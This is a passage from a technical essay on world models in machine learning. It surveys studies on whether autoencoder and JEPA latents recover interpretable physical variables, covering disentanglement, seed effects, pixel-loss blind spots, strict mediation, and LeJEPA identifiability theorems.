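Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the usual methods have suitable biases in practice. They trained variational autoencoders with six penalties meant to separate features, each at six strengths, on seven image data sets. The images showed simple shapes, cars and toys, and the researchers knew the true features. Using 50 random seeds for every combination gave them more than 12,000 models, all with ten latents and the same convolutional architecture. They used six measures, including the disentanglement score DCI-D, to rate how well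 each model had separated the features.

The choice of penalty explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores on average. The penalty and its strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Models with poor settings often scored higher than models with good settings because they had a better seed. All the models had the same data and architecture, so the seed's large effect is direct evidence that such training does not reliably produce the same set of coordinates.

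Neither reconstruction error nor the other scores that need no labels reliably identified the models with well-separated features. Settings chosen with the help of labels did fairly well on the same data set, matching or beating a random choice in 81 per cent of trials with a new seed and the same measure. That figure fell to 59 per cent on a different data set, and to 55 per cent when the measure changed too.

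Stronger penalties generally reduced the correlations between latents sampled from the encoder's distribution, as their formulas required. But for most methods, they increased the correlations between the means of that distribution, which researchers normally use as the latent vector.

The study used still images of very simple scenes, without actions or predictions, so the percentages may not carry over to world models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, also found that different measures of separation do not always agree. Even so, the seed had a large effect, so it is risky to train one model, find an interpretable latent and assume that the next run will produce it again.

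### State variables from video

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues at Columbia University, 2021) reports the same ambiguity in models that do predict. It was published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2022 as *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*. The researchers wanted a program to find the variables that describe a physical system from video alone. They filmed or simulated nine systems, from a single pendulum to a lava lamp and a fire.

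Their method uses two autoencoders. The first receives two consecutive frames, so that its input contains information about speed, and predicts the next two through a bottleneck that is still much larger than necessary. An algorithm then estimates how many independent variables the latents contain from how the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the radius gives about four times as many neighbours in a two-dimensional set and about 16 times as many in a four-dimensional set. The second autoencoder compresses the latents to the estimated number of variables. Chen and colleagues had tried shrinking the first bottleneck directly, but the predictions failed.

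The program correctly estimated the number of variables for systems with known answers, such as two for a single pendulum and four for a double pendulum. According to Columbia Engineering, it returned the same number each time the researchers restarted it, but the variables themselves were different.

Chen and colleagues had expected that more than one set of variables could describe the same system. They point out that a pendulum's kinetic and potential energy could replace its angle and angular velocity as a description of its state. The two energies don't determine which side the pendulum is on or which way it is swinging, but some other alternatives to angle and angular velocity do.

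People could not recognise the compact variables, but a neural-network probe trained on 30 per cent of the labelled data could recover familiar quantities from them. Its error was about 6 degrees for the single pendulum's angle and about 43 degrees per second for its angular velocity. In the terms used earlier, these features were roughly decodable but had no latent coordinates of their own. The compact variables gave more stable long forecasts than the larger latent vectors, but less accurate single-step forecasts.

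Even the number of variables is less certain than the restarts suggest. Columbia Engineering reports 8 for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, reran the method with 64 latents in the first stage and got about 5 for the lava lamp and 10 for the fire. They also got 4.5 for an elastic double pendulum, which has 6 variables.

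Zhang and colleagues tried to make the variables easier to understand without using labels. They assumed that people tend to choose variables that change smoothly and obey simple equations, so they trained the autoencoder together with a small predictor and penalized rapid changes in the latents. The penalty covers the first four discrete time derivatives (the change from one frame to the next, the change in that change, and so on). They rescaled each latent to a fixed range before computing the penalty, because the model could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the latents.

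The older method's latents jumped abruptly between neighbouring frames, and no formula that Zhang and colleagues tried could express them in terms of angle and angular velocity. The new latents moved smoothly, and a search for formulas fitted them closely. Their statistical dependence on the familiar variables, measured as mutual information, rose from 0.48 to 0.68 for the single pendulum. For the double pendulum it only rose from 1.35 to 1.39, which is within the variation between runs. The formula for the single pendulum's first latent, where θ is the angle, was:

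z = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

This is progress, because the latent appears to depend only on the angle. But the angle is still hard to read from the latent. The formula repeats with every full turn, so if the arm can swing full circle, almost every value of the latent matches at least two angles. For the double pendulum, the first latent also includes a small contribution from the second arm. Zhang and colleagues concede that their variables may not match the human ones perfectly. A smoothness penalty can rule out discontinuous maps M, but it may still allow maps that mix features, because the sum of two smooth features is also smooth.

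### What training favours

The reparameterisation argument shows that equally good alternatives exist, but not that training will find them. Training doesn't pick M at random. If architecture, regularisation and gradient descent all favoured the features people use, the ambiguity would hardly matter in practice.

Gradient descent on its own does not make one rotation of the latents more likely than another. Suppose that the layers next to the latents are linear and that their initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, which is a common choice. Rotating the latents turns each possible starting point into an equally likely one, and plain gradient descent preserves the rotation at every step. The same holds for reflections, and M is a reflection apart from a factor of √2. Training is therefore as likely to end at latents (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 as at s₁ and s₂.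 Optimisers that rescale each weight separately break this symmetry, as do nonlinear functions applied to individual latents. Both treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions, but that alone does not align the axes with positions and speeds.

Regularisation narrows the choice of M more than gradient descent does. A penalty that pulls latents towards a standard normal distribution disfavours extreme stretching. It also works against calibration, because a latent with a standard deviation of 1 can't equal a position in metres with a standard deviation of 20. Hua and colleagues describe a stronger case, in which the model predicts its own future latents instead of pixels. If the true state follows a particular kind of Gaussian process and the latents have unit variance and no correlations, the best model recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. This rules out every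 nonlinear M, but a rotation can still mix all the features.

The architecture can restrict the latents further. If the predictor must update each latent separately, its matrix has to be diagonal. In the two-feature world, this excludes [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]] and every other mixture, because the features shrink at different rates. Only the order and scale of the latents remain free.

That works because the two named features happen to evolve separately, unlike position and speed. Consider an object at position p that moves by its velocity v in each step while friction halves v. The next position is p + v, so p can't be updated without knowing v. However, v and p + 2v can be updated separately. The value of p + 2v stays constant, since (p + v) + 2(0.5v) = p + 2v, and it is the position where the object will come to rest. Training would push a predictor built this way to encode the stopping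 point instead of the current position. People can understand a stopping point once someone has worked out what the latent means, but a monitor that reads the latent as the current position would still be wrong.

The objection is therefore right that training narrows the options, and a designer can use this by choosing an architecture that suits the features. But training mostly favours what is simple for the network, such as smooth latents, few dimensions or separate updates. The designer has to check for each system whether this matches the human description.

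### When models agree with one another

More optimistically, capable models may converge on the same latents regardless of these details. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow because they all approximate the same reality. Ruthenis relies on a similar idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis.

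Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested it on models that predict latents without a decoder. They took seven pretrained image encoders, froze them and trained a predictor on top of each, in five simulated tasks such as moving through a maze and manipulating a rope. Six of the encoders were transformers and one, ResNet, was a convolutional network. The researchers compared the internal states of the predictors by their neighbourhoods. For each recorded state i, they found the k most similar states according to model A and according to model B, and computed the average overlap:

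score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours. Over ten passes through the data, most of the transformer-based models grew more similar to a reference model, while the ResNet-based one stayed far from it. The similarity usually fell when the predictor first transformed the encoder's output and then often rose again with training, so it was not simply a copy of what the encoders already shared. Longer training preserved the broad ordering, but the scores did not keep rising. Some convergence is unsurprising because all the predictors shared one basic design and trained on the same recordings.

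Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained networks as adapters. In the maze, the combined models still reached the goal in 72 to 90 per cent of trials. In a harder task called Wall, the best combinations succeeded in 62 and 64 per cent of trials, compared with 86 and 90 per cent for the two original models. Two combinations whose first three layers came from a third model succeeded in 2 and 0 per cent.

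These comparisons can't show that a latent matches a named feature, because they don't include named features. M, which relates the copying model to the sum-and-difference model, multiplies every distance between latent vectors by √2. Each state therefore has the same nearest neighbours in both models and the overlap is 1, but the first latent is 3 in one model and 4 in the other. Two separately trained sum-and-difference models would agree completely, even though neither would have a coordinate for s₁. The overlap can also be low when the latents match the features well. A model with latents (s₁, 100s₂) has one coordinate per feature, but s₂ almost entirely determines its neighbourhoods, so they differ from the copying model's.

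Joining models has the same limitation. A trained adapter can learn to convert one model's coordinates into the other's, so its success shows that the models contain compatible information but gives little evidence of how either model arranges it.

The reason for any convergence is disputed too. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes it to overlapping task demands, so that models that need the same coarse distinctions represent them similarly. On that account, models trained on similar tasks could all omit a feature that none of them needs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the representations converge to, and adds that measured similarity depends on the comparison data as well as on the models.

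*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance cannot resolve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, its correlations alone do not determine whether it represents "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". Similarly, a hundred models could share a latent that tracks both the resistor's resistance and its temperature, and their agreement would not show which of the two the latent represents.

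Convergence could still save a designer work. If two models encode position in compatible ways, the designer could fit a readout to one model and reuse it on the other through an adapter, though fitting the first readout would still require labels.

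## How a small prediction error can hide a wrong state

The invertible maps in the reparameterisation argument rearrange the latents without losing information, so a readout can still recover the named features. The problem is worse when the prediction error is small but a feature is missing from the latents or has the wrong value, because no readout can then recover the correct value.

### Small objects in a pixel loss

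Suppose a 64-by-64-pixel image, with intensities from 0 to 1, shows a white ball of four pixels on a black background. A reconstruction that omits the ball is wrong by 1 at four of the 4,096 pixels, so its mean squared error is 4/4,096, or about 0.001. A reconstruction that includes the ball but is 0.05 too bright everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. The reconstruction without the ball therefore has the lower error, even though it doesn't show where the ball is.

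Drawing the ball in the wrong place adds more error than omitting it, because eight pixels are wrong instead of four. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten separate places, the forecast with the lowest expected error shows it in all ten at a tenth of its brightness. This forecast's expected error is only 10 per cent lower than that of a forecast with no ball. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), a paper on predicting video of robots, describes this drift towards a blurry average as a long-standing problem of predictors trained on pixels.

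A model with unlimited capacity and training time would remove both kinds of error. Real models are limited in capacity and training time, and encoding features that change few pixels reduces prediction error the least per latent.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in a game whose outcome depends on a tiny ball. They trained five agents with world models, froze the world models and let an independently trained policy play inside them. In DreamerV3's generated game, the ball disappeared. The other models had different faults, such as a paddle that vanished or a ball that reversed direction in mid-flight.

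The researchers then added a loss on the ball's pixels alone:

L_ball = Σ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / Σ mₚ

Here p runs over the pixels, and the mask m is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. An image-segmentation program supplied the masks. Because the sum is divided by the size of the ball, omitting the four-pixel ball now costs 1 instead of 0.001, before multiplication by the weight of the new loss. Lu and colleagues trained each world model with and without this loss on the same 100,000 recorded steps. They then trained a new policy from scratch on images from the frozen model, and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21:

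| World model | Without ball loss | With ball loss |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Scores improved in four of the five models, which supports the diagnosis, but each entry is based on only three training runs, and TWISTER's results with the ball loss varied widely. The researchers also chose the weight from three candidates using the same game score, which favours the ball loss somewhat. STORM's main fault was that its generated game responded badly to the player's actions, which extra weight on the ball does not fix. The method also needs a feature with its own pixels, so it suits a ball's position but not its mass.

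Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. Ikram, Christ and colleagues (2025), in *Small Features Matter*, argue that pixel reconstruction can favour irrelevant features over small but important ones. They added a loss to DreamerV3 for predicting embeddings (the encoder's outputs) over time, and report significantly better world models and higher performance on Atari games and on control tasks with visual distractions. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) replaces reconstruction with predicting the next embedding. It compares the resulting model with Dreamer by training new decoders on each model's frozen latents. Objects that mattered for the task appeared briefly and then faded in images decoded from Dreamer's latents, but stayed visible in images decoded from the new model's latents.

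Results from larger video models suggest that pixel weighting is not the whole explanation. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested what such models retain of a hidden ball. In VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels, the readout for a ball 32 pixels wide began at 1.00 and fell to zero within four time steps. For a 16-pixel ball it began at 0.40, and for smaller balls it was zero throughout, so size mattered. But V-JEPA 2, which predicts embeddings instead of pixels, also lost the ball quickly in its released form. Its readout stayed at 0.73 or higher when the researchers used masks that covered only part of the clip's duration.

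*IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of intuitive physics, reports that the video model Cosmos failed to reconstruct a small ball after a few frames, even though the ball was still in view. The paper suggests that the component that compresses the video discards small objects, but calls this speculative.

### Different states with the same image

Even a loss that weights every feature perfectly can fail if the observation doesn't determine one of them. Suppose a single frame shows a ball at position 5, and the ball is equally likely to be moving right at 1 or 3 pixels per frame. In the next frame it will be at 6 or 8, but the best single guess under squared error is 7.

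A second frame resolves the ambiguity, since the previous position was 4 in one case and 2 in the other. But if the camera rounds positions to whole pixels, the distance between two frames can be wrong by up to one pixel, so a speed estimated from frames k steps apart can be wrong by up to 1/k pixels per frame. A model that has to tell apart two slow speeds therefore needs a long history, even though two exact positions would be enough.

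Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured how much earlier images help on CartPole, a task in which a pole is hinged to a cart. They tried to read the velocities of the cart and pole from the latents of two world models without decoders, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. With one image as input, the readout error was about 130 per cent of the error of a shuffled-target control probe. With three images, it fell to about 11 per cent for TD-MPC2 and 10 per cent for LeWM. When they also supplied the true velocities, it was below 2 per cent for both. Three images therefore supply most of the missing information, but the models extract it imperfectly.

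Temperature can be hard to infer from images, because a metal plate looks the same to an ordinary camera at 20 and at 80 degrees. A history of observations helps if it shows the cause, such as a burner that has been on for ten minutes, or an effect, such as butter melting on the plate. If two states produce the same observations under every sequence of actions, and the same history can precede both, no loss on observations can separate them. The same applies in practice if some action would separate the states but the recorded data doesn't include it. A thermometer used during training can supply the missing label. But if the two temperatures are equally common, an encoder that receives only the camera image minimizes squared error by outputting 50 degrees for both.

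In the remaining case, two states differ in a way that the next observation doesn't reveal but later ones do. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this with the board game Othello in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained five types of sequence model to predict the next move from the moves so far, and the models' top choices were legal about 90 per cent of the time. They then trained a model further to output the board itself. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. In a broader test, all the models treated two different boards more alike if the boards had the same legal moves.

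The training objective rewards accurate predictions, which don't always require a correct state. Two boards with the same legal moves can lead to very different games, but a model that only has to predict a legal next move can often represent them as the same state without increasing its prediction error. Predicting further ahead helps, as it did for velocity in PokeWorld, but only if the difference appears within the period the model has to predict.

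### Predictions that bypass the latents

A model can leave even a fully observed feature out of its latents if it has another source for that feature. If the decoder in the two-feature world also receives the current observation, the encoder can output (0, 0) for every observation while the decoder multiplies the first observed feature by 0.9 and the second by 0.5. L_pred is then zero, even though the latents carry no information about either feature.

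Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, distinguish three designs by what the prediction can use. Write h for the history of observations and actions up to the present:

- A *stateless* model predicts xₜ₊₁ directly from hₜ and aₜ, and has no latent state.
- A *leaky* model computes zₜ from hₜ, but its prediction of xₜ₊₁ uses zₜ, hₜ and aₜ.
- A *strictly mediated* model computes zₜ = E(hₜ), then ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ), then x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ). After the first step it has no access to the history.

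If a strict model predicts perfectly, its latents must contain everything in the history that matters for the next observation. Otherwise, two histories could have the same latents but require different predictions, and the model would get at least one of them wrong. A leaky model's latents don't have to contain this information, since the model can predict perfectly even with a constant latent, as in the example above.

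The guarantee covers only the next observation, so on its own it would allow a model to merge Othello boards that have the same legal moves. It also doesn't determine the model's coordinates, because the sum-and-difference model is strict and predicts perfectly.

Strictness has a second advantage in long forecasts. A strict model uses the same inputs in training and in a forecast of many steps, whereas a leaky model has learned to rely on a history of real observations that a long forecast doesn't have. In a strict model, errors also pass from step to step only through the latents. If the predictor multiplies an existing error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε, the total stays below ε/(1 − L) as long as L is less than 1. For the first feature of the two-feature world, where L is 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step can't grow beyond 0.1. Strict mediation doesn't ensure that L is less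 than 1, because L depends on the dynamics the model has learned.

Gao and colleagues tested the designs in two text-based game environments, TextWorld and ScienceWorld, where each observation describes only part of the scene. Their latent state was a list of facts written by a language model. They trained the strict version by reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through a written list. The model wrote several candidate states, several successors for each state and several predicted observations for each successor. Each candidate state or successor received the average reward of the predictions that followed from it.

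They scored predictions and latent states by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false facts and missing ones. The reference for the latent state was the set of true facts needed to produce the next observation. With the largest language model and the harder TextWorld cases, the leaky and strict versions predicted observations about equally well, at 0.693 and 0.706. Their latent states scored 0.425 and 0.531. The difference widened in longer forecasts, shown here for a medium-sized language model in TextWorld:

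| Steps ahead | Observation F1, leaky | Observation F1, strict | State F1, leaky | State F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.729 | 0.290 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.201 | 0.277 |
| 9 | 0.433 | 0.570 | 0.106 | 0.210 |

The constant latent is a worst case, not what training produced, since the leaky states were far from empty. The strict states were far from complete, and strictness was not the only thing that made them readable. Rewarding only accurate observations left most of the latent states malformed. Adding a reward for agreement between the state and the predicted observation raised the strict model's nine-step observation score from 0.345 to 0.541. The simulator also supplied the vocabulary of the facts, so the features had names from the start.

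A strict version with numerical latents, trained much like Dreamer, predicted less well than the textual one. In the harder TextWorld cases with the largest language model, the numerical version scored 0.547 and the textual version scored 0.706. In these environments, the form of the latents affected prediction at least as much as whether the model could bypass them.

Gao and colleagues note that the classical autoencoder world models, including the earlier Dreamers, are strict by construction, while some newer ones are not. For instance, Dreamer 4's predictor receives the whole sequence of past latents. Whether a model is strict also depends on what counts as its latent state. DreamerV3 is strict if the state includes both its recurrent memory and its encoded latent. But if a designer wants position in the encoded latent alone, the predictor can still bypass that latent by using the recurrent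 memory.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well using a rule that fits the data but leaves out the variables people use to explain them. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions, using 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. The transformer predicts from the whole history, which makes it stateless in Gao and colleagues' terms, and it is not an autoencoder world model.

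To test whether the transformer used Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small amount of new data and examined how it generalised. A model that already uses masses and distances should learn the gravitational force from a few examples, because the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest badly.

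The researchers then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its output. They did this for five separate samples of systems and got five different laws. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to the correct law every time, so the formula search was not to blame.

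The result shows that near-perfect prediction does not necessarily make the force easy to learn. But it is less surprising given that the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse around its sun. A model can continue an ellipse without calculating any force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from design choices that are easy to change. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Each bin started with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. In the released model, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. In small experiments on sine waves, they found that doubling the number of bins multiplied 1 − R² by about 2.5, and that doubling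 the data divided it by about 2.2.

They therefore used continuous coordinates, but small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model robust to its own errors, and it then predicted better than the version with bins.

But the model still did not represent force precisely. With 100 past positions as input, a linear probe read the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues restricted the input to the last two positions, the scores reversed, to about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Newton's laws suggest why. For a short time step Δt, the next position r is approximately

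rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + (Δt)² · (force per unit mass at rₜ)

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The model has only two positions to work from, so it has to calculate the force to get the rest right.

The version with the more precise force variables predicted less accurately. A longer history gave lower errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a fitted ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. Choosing between these models by prediction error would therefore favor the one that represents force less accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based version would do better in situations unlike its training data.

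The reply doesn't fully answer the original study. It relies on linear probes, which Vafa and colleagues had avoided because probes don't show what a model uses. In the new data, the force depends only on the planet's current position, so both versions received all the information about the force and differed only in how directly they encoded it. Liu and colleagues used one short time step, whereas half of the original sequences had six-month steps, in which the Earth completes half an orbit and the approximation above fails. Still, the reply makes it hard to read the original result as a general limit of transformers. The designer got force variables by knowing in advance that two positions are enough.

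### High rewards with poor latents

People often judge a world model by how well an agent performs with it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether high rewards are evidence of accurate latents, using tasks so simple that failure would be informative. In Pendulum, an agent must swing a pole upright and balance it; in CartPole, it must do the same by moving a cart; and in Reacher, it must bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target.

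They compared three types of world model. DreamerV3 learns from image reconstruction and rewards, TD-MPC2 from rewards and latent prediction, and LeWM from latent prediction alone. They trained each type with either the true physical state or images as input, normally using four random seeds per condition. They tested the models on 1,000 recordings per task of largely random actions.

Their measure of the dynamics is latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recording and predicts the latents H steps ahead, using the recorded actions but no further observations. LRC is the R² between these predicted latents and the ones the encoder produces from what actually happened, so 100 per cent is perfect. On CartPole, ten steps ahead, the results were:

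| Model | True state as input | Images | Images and true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Every model predicted its latents less well from images than from the true state. Part of the problem was velocity, which probes recovered much less accurately from image-trained models than from state-trained ones. They recovered positions about equally well from both. On CartPole, DreamerV3's velocity error was 2.3 per cent of the control's with state inputs and 9.5 per cent with images. The errors were largest at high speeds, where a wrong velocity harms a forecast most.

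Supplying the true velocities at the start of a forecast helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not DreamerV3. The researchers suggest that DreamerV3 uses the velocities when it encodes observations but lacks them when it predicts without observations, which could create a mismatch.

The rest of the gap seems to come from how hard it is to recover the state from pixels. To separate this difficulty from the effect of missing information, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the CartPole images with the true state, scrambled by up to three layers of an invertible nonlinear function. The scrambling preserved all the information, but LeWM's forecasts got worse with each layer, and it solved the task only with no scrambling or one layer. Its position error was about 0.5 per cent with one layer and above 1.5 per cent with two. An accurate single-step readout was not enough to solve the task, since the image-trained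 model had a position error of only about 1 per cent and still failed.

An agent can earn a high reward even when its world model forecasts badly. On CartPole, TD-MPC2 earned 878 when trained on the true state and 865 when trained on single images plus the true velocities, but its LRC at 30 steps was 83.4 per cent in the first case and 5.0 per cent in the second. Its policy and value networks also learn from rewards, so they may compensate for bad forecasts. LeWM has no such networks. A separate planner chooses its actions by trying them out in the world model, so bad forecasts lead directly to bad actions. LeWM earned 757 with the true state and 151 with three images.

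LeWM's higher LRC may partly reflect its training data, half of which came from the same random policy used to test all three models. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own play. LRC also covers all the latents, so errors in latents unrelated to the physical state can lower it. Neither point explains why state inputs worked so much better than images within each model type. For all three types trained on images, the forecasts also left the true path within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time, when the researchers decoded them into positions and angles.

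None of the models trained on images solves the task by faithfully modelling its dynamics. The researchers conclude the same of every model they studied, but that is too strong for the state-trained LeWM, which solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9 per cent at 30 steps.

Lu and colleagues found the same disconnect in Atari games. The STORM agent scored 18.7 in Pong, but a new policy trained from scratch inside its frozen world model scored −21.0, the lowest possible result. With DreamerV3, the original agent scored −5.5 and the new policy scored −20.9. For each of the four world models tested, new policies did worse than the original agents in at least 22 of 26 games.

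Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent may not need a reliable world model because it keeps collecting real experience and retraining the model on it, so the model only has to be accurate near what the agent is currently doing. To test this, they froze the world models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent pattern. Continual retraining therefore only partly explains how agents can perform well with poor world models.

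## When prediction alone recovers the world's variables

Even if the last two sections are right, the latents may not need feature labels. Labels are expensive, they cover only the features someone thought of in advance, and their errors pass into the model. The reparameterisation argument applies to losses that depend on the latents only through the decoder, and it assumes nothing about the world. If the loss also depends on the latents directly, and the world has a suitable structure, most of the alternative models no longer score equally well. The models that still do might all contain the true features, including some nobody thought to label.

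Several theorems from 2026 formalize this idea as guarantees. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that the latents recover the world's variables up to a rotation in a world without actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers worlds with actions and adds a condition on how the actions vary. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotation ambiguity, so only the order and signs of the latents remain undetermined.

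### Why distortion makes latents harder to predict

LeJEPA is a method for training an encoder without a decoder. It belongs to the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict latents instead of pixels. The theorem concerns a world of n independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, which change according to

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here s′ is the next state and η is fresh standard normal noise. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a feature's current and next values, and it is the same for every feature. The square root keeps each variance at 1. An unknown process g turns states into observations, so the latents are r(s) = E(g(s)), as before. The encoder has to minimise the average of

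‖r(s′) − r(s)‖²

while its n latents stay independent and standard normal. Without that constraint, it could reach zero by giving every observation the same latents.

Since each latent has a variance of 1, its average squared change is 2 − 2c, where c is the correlation between its successive values. The best encoder therefore has the latents with the highest c. To find them, Klindt and colleagues split each latent into a linear part, a degree-2 part made of squares and products of features, a degree-3 part, and so on. These parts are uncorrelated with one another, and a part of degree d has a correlation of only ρᵈ between successive steps. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of the latent's variance that come from each degree, then

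c = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

and c equals ρ only if the latent is entirely linear. Suppose ρ is 0.9. A linear latent has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is 80 per cent linear and 20 per cent quadratic has 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Every nonlinear distortion costs something in this way, even if a decoder could undo it perfectly.

The theorem follows almost at once. The loss is never below 2(1 − ρ)n, and an encoder reaches that minimum only if

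r(s) = Qs

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Q remains because rotating all the latents changes neither the distances between them nor their joint normal distribution. The sum-and-difference encoder, divided by √2, is one of the optimal encoders. It turns the state (3, 1) into (2.83, 1.41), and its loss is exactly that of the copying encoder. The theorem therefore guarantees that every feature is linearly decodable, but not that any feature has its own coordinate.

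The result matters for autoencoders even though LeJEPA has no decoder, because the theorem is about the encoder and a designer can add LeJEPA's loss and constraint when training an autoencoder. Rotating the features loses no information, so an ideal decoder can still reconstruct the input, and rotations remain the only optima of the combined objective.

### What the guarantee depends on

The normal distribution is essential to the result. Klindt and colleagues consider a wider class of worlds, in which independent features keep the same distribution over time and receive additive noise, and prove a converse: if every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance latents is linear, the features must be Gaussian. When a feature changes continuously under constant noise, its most predictable function φ satisfies an equation of the form

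φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −κφ

where p is the feature's probability density and κ a positive constant. If φ is a straight line, φ(s) = as + b, then φ″ is zero and (log p)′ = −κ(s + b/a). The logarithm of the density is then a downward parabola, which is the definition of a normal distribution. For any other density, the most predictable function always rises or always falls, but it is curved. The encoder can then preserve the order of a feature's values while distorting the spacing between them.

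This reverses the situation in linear independent component analysis (ICA), where Gaussian sources are the ones that can't be separated. The two results are compatible because the methods remove different ambiguities. LeJEPA uses the Gaussian to rule out nonlinear distortion but leaves the rotation undetermined, and linear ICA can't recover that rotation when the sources are Gaussian.

No real encoder reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and ε the distance of the latents' covariance matrix from the identity matrix. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation Q satisfies

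average of ‖r(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and ε = 0.01, D is 0.05 and the bound is about 0.054. Increasing ρ to 0.99 with the same δ and ε raises the bound to about 0.67. When successive states are nearly identical, as in most video, even a badly distorted latent changes little between steps, so a small excess loss is weaker evidence of good recovery.

Another theorem is that if r(s) = Qs and rotating the state does not change the costs, planning in the latents gives the same best actions, at the same cost, as planning in the true state. Distance to a goal, such as an arm's distance from its target, meets the condition on costs if the encoder also supplies the goal's latents. A rule about one feature, such as a safety monitor's limit on a named quantity, does not, because a rotation changes the value the rule refers to.

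### Tests with and without Gaussian data

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem in simulations that met its assumptions. They scrambled between 2 and 4,096 features with a nonlinear function and trained LeJEPA on the result. With up to 2,048 features, a linear probe recovered them with an R² above 0.999. With 4,096, the R² fell to 0.66, but larger training batches restored it to 0.999. The encoder's architecture was matched to the scrambling function, so these simulations confirm the theorem but don't show how easily an ordinary image encoder would reach the optimum.

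A harder test used images of Reacher, the two-jointed arm. When the researchers drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, a linear probe reached 0.95 for ρ of 0.9 or more, and 0.67 for ρ of 0.3. They then took the angles from 10,000 episodes in which a policy was moving the arm towards targets. The pairs of images came from frames a fixed number of steps apart:

| Frames apart | Correlation, joint 1 | Correlation, joint 2 | Probe R², joint 1 | Probe R², joint 2 |
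|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

In the other direction, a linear function of the angles never explained more than half the variance in the latents. The arm and the rendering were the same as before, so the drop came from how the policy moved the arm. Klindt and colleagues point out that the policy's data break several assumptions: the angles are not Gaussian, they wrap around at the joint limits, and the two joints move at different speeds.

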